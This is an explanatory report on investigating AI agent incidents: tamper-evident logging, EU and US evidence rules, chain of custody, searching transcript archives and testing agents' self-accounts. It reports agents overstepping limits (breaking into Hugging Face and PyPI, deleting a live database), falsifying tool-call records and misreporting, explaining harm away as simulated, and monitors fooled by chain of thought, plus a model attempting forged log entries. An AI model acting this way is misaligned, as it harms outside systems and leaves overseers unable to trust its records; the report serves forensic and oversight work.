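In one test, the program found 109 of 115 deliberate alterations but also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The number of false flags fell to one only after the researchers had seen the logs and extended the list of exceptions. In a later test, they fixed the checking rules before the agents ran, and the program found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The later result is therefore the better guide to how the method would perform on a new case. Groups of three people who read the logs without the outside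 record and decided by majority noticed only 37% of the alterations.

In the hardest test, an AI model that had the checking rules tried to add false entries that would get past them. The original rules missed 35 of its 100 attempts. A stricter version, which the researchers repaired after the first 50 attempts, caught all of the remaining 50 but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one coding program.

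The recorder has to capture the agent's actions as well as its conversation with the model. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the record of the conversation contained the same false result. The separate record of programs still showed the failure, and it exposed the deception in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

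These runs lasted at most seven minutes, whereas those in Anthropic's incidents involved at least 10 hours of active work. Dai and colleagues also enforced the separation strictly. The agent's software could connect to the outside world only through the recorder and had no permission to write to the recorder's database. Putting the log on another server is not enough if the agent can break into that server. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents eventually gained administrator access to Artifactory, so they could have reached a log kept there.

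A recorder that the agent cannot reach may still be under the vendor's control. Dai and colleagues checked their own records against copies kept by the model's provider, and all 708 requests and replies matched. That check works when one company runs the agent and another supplies the model. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI did both, so it would have held both sets of records. An investigator would need hashes that OpenAI had sent outside the company at the time, or records from another company such as Hugging Face.

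### What tamper evidence costs

The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues takes about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. A run with 10,000 actions would need about half a second of computing and 5 megabytes of storage. Most of their test data were synthetic, but the delay was similarly small in five real runs of a coding agent.

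Other proposals report overhead of the same order. *AuditWeave* (2026), a tool for recording AI-assisted work, logged about 44,600 hash-chained events per second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each. This was 93 times slower than adding plain entries to a list in memory, but steps such as calling a model usually take tens of milliseconds or more. The checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, which also cover the agent's identity and permissions, took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, or about 0.02% of a one-second model call. The measurement comes from one laptop and does not show how the system would perform with thousands of agents.

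Speed is therefore unlikely to stop companies from adopting tamper-evident logs. Storage could be a bigger obstacle if the log contains everything an investigator wants. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's chain of thought, partly because it raises privacy concerns and providers may forbid customers to log it. Their recorder could establish which commands an agent ran, but it would not preserve the agent's reasoning, which METR used to study why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

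### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping rules for systems it classes as "high-risk" based on their use. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

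Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control, according to activemind.legal's copy of *Article 19*. Six months is much longer than Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025.

Neither article requires hashes, signatures, outside time-stamps or any other way of detecting alteration, and neither requires anyone other than the provider to hold a copy. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The Act allows fines for giving misleading information to the EU's AI Office, which would cover some altered logs. But the office would first have to notice the alteration, and it might have no way to do so with an ordinary log.

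The rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for them but did not change the text of Articles 12 and 19. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

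Technical standards may require more than the law does. The draft European logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, has a clause on "log protection", according to the contents list in iTeh Standards' preview, and was still awaiting approval in September 2026. A separate draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires an agent's audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao notes that this draft creates no legal duty, and that its minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum without showing an investigator where a confidential file went.

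## Keeping evidence intact from seizure to report

Even if a company has kept a perfect log, investigators could change it when they copy, move or search it. The chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard, covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also covers analysis and reporting.

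### The steps of custody

Suppose investigators are examining a laptop on which an employee ran an AI agent. They begin by listing every device and account that might hold relevant data. For the laptop, they note the serial number, where they found it and whether it was on. The serial number keeps the laptop from being confused with another machine, and the full list makes it harder for anyone to argue later that the investigators examined only the evidence that suited them.

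They then disconnect the laptop from every network so that nobody can delete files remotely. Next they make a forensic copy of its drive, which includes every readable bit, even the space where deleted files may remain. An ordinary file copy would leave out deleted files and could change the dates on the originals. A device called a write blocker lets the investigators read the drive but prevents their computer from changing it.

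The investigators copy the drive and hash both the original and the copy. Matching hashes rule out copying errors, and the investigators can hash the copy again later to check that it has not changed. They lock the original away so that another expert can make a fresh copy if anyone disputes theirs. They analyze only the copy, because opening a file can alter it.

Whenever the evidence changes hands, both people record the time and the reason, so there is no period when an unknown person had access. The investigators also record each step of the analysis, including the software version, settings and search terms. Another examiner can then repeat the work and catch errors, such as a wrong time-zone setting that moved every event by an hour.

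Investigators cannot always take all of these steps. A company may be unable to switch off a server that its customers depend on, and the data on a running server change while investigators copy them, so a later hash of the server will not match the hash of the copy. The copy's hash can still reveal any later changes to the copy, but investigators need other evidence that they copied the data accurately, such as a record of the commands they used.

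### What a gap in custody costs

How much a gap in custody weakens evidence depends on who had access and what they could have changed. In the earlier example of the missing customer file, the investigator began with odds of 1 to 4 that the agent, and not an employee, had deleted it. Suppose she finds a log entry containing the deletion command, sent from the agent's session. She puts the probability of such an entry at 0.9 if the agent deleted the file and 0.001 if the employee did. The likelihood ratio is 900, which raises the probability that the agent did it to 99.6%.

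She then learns that the drive spent a weekend in an unlocked office before anyone hashed it. She estimates that a guilty employee would have had a 5% chance of planting the entry:

P(entry if the employee did it) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

likelihood ratio ≈ 0.9 / 0.051 ≈ 18

The probability that the agent did it falls to about 82%. A more reliable log would not help, because the 5% chance of planting caps the ratio at 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. The same gap would affect weaker evidence much less, lowering an entry's ratio from 9 (0.9 against 0.1) to about 6. A copy hashed before the weekend would remove the doubt, and a matching record from a server the employee could not reach would reduce it.

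### What AI systems add

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the established forensic guides do not describe AI evidence in detail. AI Investigations adds that no standard exists for preserving an agent's session or its context window at the moment of failure.

An agent's behaviour depends on its model's weights (the numbers training produced) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). It also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, documents the software retrieved and added to the input, the state of the agent's tools, and any notes the agent saved from earlier sessions. Several companies may hold these components, and each component can change separately.

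Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears, starting with the most fragile:

| Evidence | When it disappears | Who may be able to save it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's intermediate calculations | During a request or soon after | Almost nobody, unless the model's host prepared in advance |
| The full input, including the system prompt and retrieved passages | When the request ends, unless software saves it | The agent's operator or the model's host |
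| Tool calls and replies in transit | As they arrive | Anyone already recording the traffic |
| The memory of the agent's running program | When the program stops | The agent's operator |
| Logs of requests and replies | At the end of the retention period | The operator or the model's host |
| The store of documents for retrieval | When somebody next updates it | The operator |
| The agent's saved notes and action records | When software overwrites them | The operator |
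| Model weights | Seldom, but the host may retire a version | The model's developer |
| Training data and history | Seldom | The model's developer |

Sampling settings and the model's version number often take up only a few lines in a configuration file. A routine update can replace that file, so an investigator should copy the settings and version number along with the logs.

Investigators can hash weights and documents like any other files, but a business that rents access to a model does not have the weights. Its provider may also change the model without telling anyone, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it.

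Even if investigators preserve everything, the agent may not repeat what it did, because models usually generate text partly at random. A single rerun with a different result is only weak evidence that the original record is false.

### Stopping an agent without erasing its memory

When an agent is doing damage, the obvious response is to shut it down. But shutting down its program erases the program's memory, which may hold the only copy of the text the model was working from. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a guide for people responding to an incident, recommends the mildest of four measures that will stop the harm:

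1. Revoke the agent's passwords and access keys at the services it uses.
2. Disconnect its machine from the network.
3. Suspend its program, which freezes it with its memory intact.
4. Kill the program or cut the power, after photographing the screen if possible.

If anyone is in physical danger, their safety comes before preserving evidence. The guide also warns against relying on a command to stop the agent, which failed in the case of the Meta director's inbox.

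Revoking access does not guarantee that the agent's memory stays intact, contrary to the guide's claim. The agent keeps running, and each failed action adds an error message to its context. Enough of these messages could trigger compaction and replace the text the investigator wants. Disconnecting the network also risks losing the memory if the model runs on another company's servers, because the agent's program may crash when it cannot reach the model. A responder should therefore suspend the program soon after revoking its access, even if the damage has stopped.

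### The first hour after an agent deletes a database

Suppose a retailer's coding agent deletes the order database at 02:58. The agent's program runs on a rented server, and another company hosts the model. An alert wakes an engineer at 03:05.

She writes down the time and checks whether the agent is still active. The guide suggests watching for a minute if that is safe, because the agent's actions are evidence. This agent has started deleting backups, so at 03:07 she disables its database and cloud credentials. She does not delete them, because that may also remove the records of what they allowed.

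At 03:09 she suspends the agent's program. She saves the text on the screen and then takes a snapshot of the server, checking that it includes memory, because many cloud snapshots copy only the disk. She does this first because a crash or an automatic restart could destroy the agent's working text at any moment. That text may show whether the agent still had its instruction to leave the live database alone. If she did not know how to save the memory, under the guide she would move on rather than spend the hour learning.

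By 03:20 she turns to the database. She extends the period in which the hosting service can recover it and copies the server's transaction log, which may show what was deleted and which account sent the command. She restores the data onto a new server because restoring onto the old one could overwrite that log.

At 03:35 she copies the agent's whole folder, including its message history, saved notes, system prompt and sampling settings, and hashes each file. She also copies the documents the agent could retrieve. At 03:45 she asks the model's host to keep its logs for the account and to confirm the exact model version. The request can wait until 03:45 if the host keeps logs for 30 days. If the account has zero data retention, her copy may be the only one.

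In the last ten minutes, she and the colleague who gave the agent its task each write down what they remember before comparing notes. Neither asks the agent to explain itself, because the question and answer would become part of its record. She also looks for scheduled jobs or other agents that the agent may have started.

Throughout the hour she records each of her own actions and its time, because her logins and copies appear in the same logs as the agent's. Finally, she sends the hashes to the company's outside lawyers, so that someone else can show what the files contained that night.

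AI Investigations calls its guide an early version that nobody has yet tested in a real incident. Its order differs slightly from Dehghantanha and Homayoun's, which puts a model's request logs ahead of the agent's own saved records. In this example the agent's folder is more urgent, because it is on a machine that staff are about to repair.

### Getting the evidence accepted in a US court

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. This standard is low, so evidence with a gap in custody is often still admissible, but the other side can cite the gap as a reason for the jury to doubt it.

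Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can meet the standard by describing the system that produced a record and showing that the system gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability, which are different because a genuine log can still be wrong.

Since December 2017, Rule 902 has let parties replace some live testimony with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, usually with matching hashes as proof. The retailer's database administrator could certify the transaction log under Rule 902(13), and whoever copied the agent's folder could certify the copy under Rule 902(14). The retailer would have to give the other side notice and a chance to inspect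 the material.

Proposed Rule 707 deals with reliability. It would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert opinion. The rule would probably cover an AI program's conclusion, drawn from thousands of transcripts, that an agent had acted deliberately, but not a plain record of the agent's tool calls.

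Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance it, as its chair, Jesse Furman (2026), explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The committee revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI produced its output. Under the draft's commentary, courts would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. In June the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. By the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*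 described officials as moving towards shelving the AI rules.

A separate working draft, Rule 901(c), could matter more for custody. If one side produced enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated an item, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The drafters had fake recordings in mind, but their definition includes text, so the rule might also cover a transcript falsified by an agent. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter has proposed that the listed grounds for a challenge include custody gaps that create an opportunity for tampering. The committee has not approved this draft either. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents reported a deepfake challenge.

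### The EU's rule on altering the system

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The provider must also investigate, but until it informs the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

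AI Investigations reduces this to a general instruction not to alter the system, which is a sensible precaution but broader than the legal prohibition. The prohibition covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, and only until the provider has told the authorities about them. Revoking an agent's passwords to stop the harm would probably not breach it, but retraining the model to test a theory about the cause probably would, unless the provider informed the authorities first.

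Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act's remaining provisions took effect on that date unless the July amendments had postponed them, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 73 is in Chapter IX, whereas the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

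The practical effect is less certain, because the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply in 2027 and 2028, on the same dates as the Act's logging requirements. A regulator could reply that the legislators did not postpone Article 73. They did postpone the duty of businesses that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about a serious incident. Until those dates, a provider that does investigate under Article 73 may hear about an incident late and find few logs.

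The retailer's coding agent would probably fall outside Article 73 even after 2028, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use under the Act. In that case, the Act would not stop the company from changing the agent the same night, so preserving the evidence would depend on the engineer copying it first.

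## Searching records too large to read

Investigators who preserve every record of an incident can end up with more text than anyone could read. METR and Redwood's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had about 1,300 transcripts from the period of the Hugging Face attack, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for the whole set.

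When there are too many records to read, investigators search in steps. They choose a population of records, run a quick filter such as a keyword search over it, and have an AI model review whatever the filter flags. People then check a sample of the results. A record lost at one step never reaches the next, so small losses add up. If the population contains 90% of the incidents, the filter passes 90% of those, and the model recognises 90% of what it receives, the search finds about 73% of the incidents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

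### Choosing which records to search

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. To move quickly, Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. The missing set contained the fourth incident, which even a better reviewer could not have found without the transcript.

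METR and Redwood could measure gaps in their collection of transcripts. The agents had turned part of the Artifactory server into a message board, where about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files. If the investigators had every relevant transcript, they should have been able to trace each message to the action that posted it.

OpenAI had initially given METR and Redwood about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The two groups drew 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned the attack, and traced only three of those 15 to their authors. A more careful search by OpenAI traced six of the same 15, so the first search had missed some authors and made coverage look worse than it was. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

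OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set, by searching for the board's name. The investigators drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent trace them:

| Result of the trace | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Some transcripts stopped early, and others were missing stretches because an agent's software environment had reset. With 93 successes in a sample of 100, the true figure could be as low as 87%, at 95% confidence.

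The larger set also changed the findings. Only after receiving it did the investigators learn that agents had falsified some of their tool-call records.

The test could have missed an agent that joined the attack without using the board, since that agent would have left no message to trace and a search for the board's name would not have found its transcript. The earlier set reduces this risk somewhat because OpenAI chose it by different signs. METR and Redwood also found agents exchanging files through outside services, although their scans suggested that this was a small share of the communication.

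### What a keyword filter discards

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The transcripts included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking and records from training. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

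The first stage therefore discarded about 472 million transcripts, or 98%, before Claude reviewed any. This is a sensible way to look for attacks over the internet, which usually leave an address in the transcript, but a poor way to look for an agent that damaged files on the company's own network. It would also miss an attack if the relevant tool call was missing from the log.

An investigator can test a filter by sampling what it rejected. The agents began their messages with "zz", so METR and Redwood kept 1.2 million of the about 20 million entries from the part of Artifactory that held the board. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

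How much an empty sample shows depends on its size. Suppose a share *p* of the rejected records are incidents and an investigator reads *n* of them at random. The probability that she finds none is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest share that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none, she solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small *p*, taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an investigator who reads 300 randomly chosen rejected transcripts and finds no incident can say with 95% confidence that incidents make up no more than about 1% of all the rejected transcripts.

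Finding no incidents in a sample of 300 would show very little about Anthropic's archive, because the 3/n limit of one per cent would still allow 4.7 million incidents among 472 million transcripts. To show that the archive held no more than 100 undiscovered incidents, reviewers would have to read about 14 million of the rejected transcripts, more than the filter passed to Claude. The limit also assumes that the reader recognises every incident in the sample. If she recognises only half, it doubles to 6/n.

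### Finding four out of four

Since sampling cannot rule out rare incidents in a huge archive, investigators also need to know how reliably their search detects an incident that is there. Anthropic's second scan found all four of the incidents it already knew about. That sounds like a perfect score, but a mediocre search could achieve it by luck. If the search detects each incident with probability *d*, and the detections are independent, it finds all four with probability *d*^4:

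| Detection rate | Chance of finding all four |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 47% | 5% |

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. (The rule of three is too rough for a sample of four.)

A search with that detection rate would miss a single unknown incident 53% of the time, so finding nothing new would have a likelihood ratio of 0.53 for one more incident against none. If there were five unknown incidents, it would miss all of them only about 4% of the time (0.53^5). Even on this pessimistic assumption, the scan is weak evidence against one further incident like the known ones, but good evidence against five or more.

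The true detection rate for other kinds of incident could be even lower, because the known cases may have shaped the search. Anthropic ran the second scan after it had found all four cases, and all four involved internet access, which the first stage looked for. The same partner had also built the evaluations they came from, so they are closer to one repeated test than to four independent tests.

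Anthropic's own scans had originally found the four incidents. If Claude tends to misread some kind of incident, that kind would probably have stayed unknown and been missing from the test too. Reports from victims might not have filled the gap. Of the three organisations in the July disclosure, the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

### How AI reviewers go wrong

METR and Redwood relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They ran 12 searches across the full dataset, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest and wrote reports.

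The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For some of the searches, METR and Redwood did not have time to read much of the output.

They caught several errors. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search aimed at tampering led to 96 transcripts with falsified calls, but it missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board.

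Other mistakes favoured the agents under review. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and had labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to look again, it suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

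METR and Redwood worried that such readings had made the agents' behavior look better than it was. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

A reviewer can also accept the explanation given by the model it is reviewing. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the transcript of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's chain of thought described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%.

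Removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor caught the incident with the internal research model, but probably only because that model's chain of thought identified the harm. An investigator should run the review both with and without the chain of thought, and follow up on flags from either.

Anthropic also used AI models to classify the results of its follow-up experiments, and could not check every classification by hand. It had more confidence in comparisons between experiments than in absolute rates. Suppose a model stops its attack in 50% of runs under one condition and 10% under another, but the AI grader detects only 60% of the stops. The measured rates would be 30% and 6%. Both are too low, but the first is still five times the second, provided that the grader misses the same share of stops in both conditions.

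### Making an AI review more credible

The most direct way to check a search is to plant test cases. Someone who did not design the search adds transcripts of staged incidents to the population, and the investigators count how many the search finds. If it finds all 59 planted transcripts, they can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of such cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The planted transcripts should go in before the filter runs so that they test every later step. Some should lack the features the designers expected, and some should contain reasoning that explains the harm away.

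Test cases that are too easy make a method look more accurate than it is, as METR and Redwood found when they checked a different part of their work. Their transcripts did not include a time for each action, so they estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They tested the method by hiding each known time in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The median was low because known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests fell where estimation was easy.

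The investigators then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and their estimates for the other ten were right to within a few minutes. The sample is small, but it let the investigators check their times against someone else's records.

Using reviewers from different model families also helps. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of incidents will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones. If both reviewers are the same model, the combined rate is likely to be closer to 20%, as the case of the mislabelled code change suggests. Another company's model may still miss some of the same incidents, since developers train on much of the same text, but investigators can use planted cases to measure how much the errors overlap. Choosing a model that took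 no part in the incident also reduces the risk that the reviewer covers for copies of itself.

Human checks are more informative when blind. The checkers should receive a random mix of flagged and rejected transcripts and judge them before seeing the AI's verdict or summary. METR and Redwood mostly read passages that AI agents had picked out, and acknowledged that the agents' biases had probably influenced their impressions.

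Human readers in the tests by Dai and colleagues also missed most of the altered logs, so two checkers should judge each case separately and compare their answers. Because a single transcript can take more than a week to read, they will usually see only parts of it. Some of those parts should be chosen at random, since a checker who reads only what the AI reviewer selected cannot discover what the AI overlooked.

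## What the AI system says about itself

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible, and according to AI Investigations, it also fabricated records. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Investigators can check a claim like that against the database, but they have no equivalent check on an agent's account of why it acted. A model asked to explain itself generates an answer from the transcript and the question, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that the answer describes what produced the earlier action. AI Investigations therefore advises investigators to treat an agent's statements about itself as artifacts, not testimony. A statement is still evidence, but its weight depends on how often the model would produce it if it were false.

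The chain of thought has an advantage over later answers because the model writes it before acting. Researchers call it faithful when it reflects the reasoning that led to the action. A model can write unfaithful reasoning without lying, for example by leaving out an influence or justifying a step it would have taken anyway.

### The judgement Anthropic withdrew

In July 2026 Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, malfunctions in which the model has no aim that conflicts with its developer's. Anthropic inferred that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence for that belief was that Claude repeatedly stated it in its chain of thought.

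In September Anthropic withdrew the inference, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm.

According to the prompts, there was no internet access, so it was reasonable at first to believe this was a simulation. The dispute is over whether that belief stayed reasonable and whether the attacks depended on it.

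A closer reading of the transcripts already raised doubts. While trying to register on PyPI, Mythos 5 wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on. Anthropic also found five places where the model responded to signs of a real network by noting that its next step would work whether or not the network was real, though none of those steps was harmful.

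The July explanation also fitted Opus 4.7 poorly. The model wrote that it had found a real website, and later that the site had 433 real users. It treated the site as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the site was reachable from the exercise network.

A chain of thought can show that a model considered a possibility. If a possibility is missing from the chain of thought, that is much weaker evidence that the model did not consider it, because models do not write down everything that influences them.

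### Showing the same evidence to a fresh instance

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed each tool output from the PyPI incident to a separate instance of the model, without the earlier context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet for only about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for 27%.

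The comparison is uneven because the researchers asked the fresh instances a direct question that nobody had asked the original one. But excluding the outputs the original instance did not address raises the 1% only to about 1.5%. A better defence is that Mythos 5 had read a prompt ruling out internet access and the fresh instances had not. Someone who starts out nearly certain that a network is simulated can reasonably stay doubtful after several signs that it is real, but should recognise them as signs and become less certain as they accumulate. The test is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 did not simply lack the ability to interpret what it saw.

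The internal research model judged 66% of its evidence to be from a real system when it saw each piece alone and 31% during the incident, a smaller gap. It also put more effort into testing whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens. Some results were misleading, such as replies that seemed too fast for a real connection. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

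### Asking the model afterwards

Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a human and collected the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and after the first context compaction it was close to zero. It jumped to about 40% after the second. Compaction changes only the text the model sees, so the jump suggests that the answers depended heavily on how that text was written.

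If an investigator had questioned the model only at the end of its first stretch of work, the model would have seemed sincerely unaware of any danger. But its earlier answers suggest that it could recognize the danger when it chose its plan.

The share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question described the reply as a private note that operators would not read. When Mythos 5 admitted to some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance of harm from 5% to between 1% and 2% without receiving new evidence.

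Apparent confessions depend just as much on the question. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When the researchers then asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The internal research model at least partly admitted bias in every answer after a questioner told it that it had been explaining away evidence.

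Each of those questions contained the accusation. Suppose a model confesses to bias whenever its reasoning was biased, but also in 40% of cases where it was sound. A confession then has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. To measure the actual rate of false confessions, an investigator should make the same accusation about transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong.

Statements of intention have a similar weakness. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

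### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling tests an explanation without relying on the model's account of itself. The investigator changes one detail in the transcript, runs the model from that point many times, and compares its actions with those in unedited reruns. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that weakened that belief should have made it attack less often.

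Anthropic reran the model from the moment before it committed to the upload, adding signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%. Its behaviour did not change with its stated belief, which is strong evidence against the simple form of the July explanation.

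A blunter edit worked. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, no run uploaded the package by the original route, although 22% searched for a simulated way to do it. So whether the target was real did affect the model's behaviour, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the context, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and 40% when three turns did. The model never stopped in reruns without a reminder.

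For Opus 4.7, resampling supported what the model had written. Its chain of thought had accepted that the company was real and assumed that the exercise covered it. Further proof that the company was real should then have made little difference, while evidence about permission should have made a large one:

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Runs that still accessed the company's site |
|---|---|
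| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Resampling can also show that a reassuring event was luck. In the original incident, the internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised a real company. Only 5.5% of reruns from the same point stopped within ten actions. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (0.945^12 ≈ 0.51). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

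The same model behaved very differently when the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun, it gave up within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. This fits a model that had been unwilling to leave a task unfinished, and is hard to reconcile with one that wanted to attack outsiders.

These reruns have weaknesses too. They begin partway through transcripts that already contain the model's misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invents the tool outputs, which may differ from what a real system would have returned.

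### Looking inside the model

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model as it runs. The first describes this internal activity in a paragraph, and the second scores how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of those (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. With the second tool, Anthropic found activity associated with words of doubt, such as "perhaps", slightly more often than in comparable text (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

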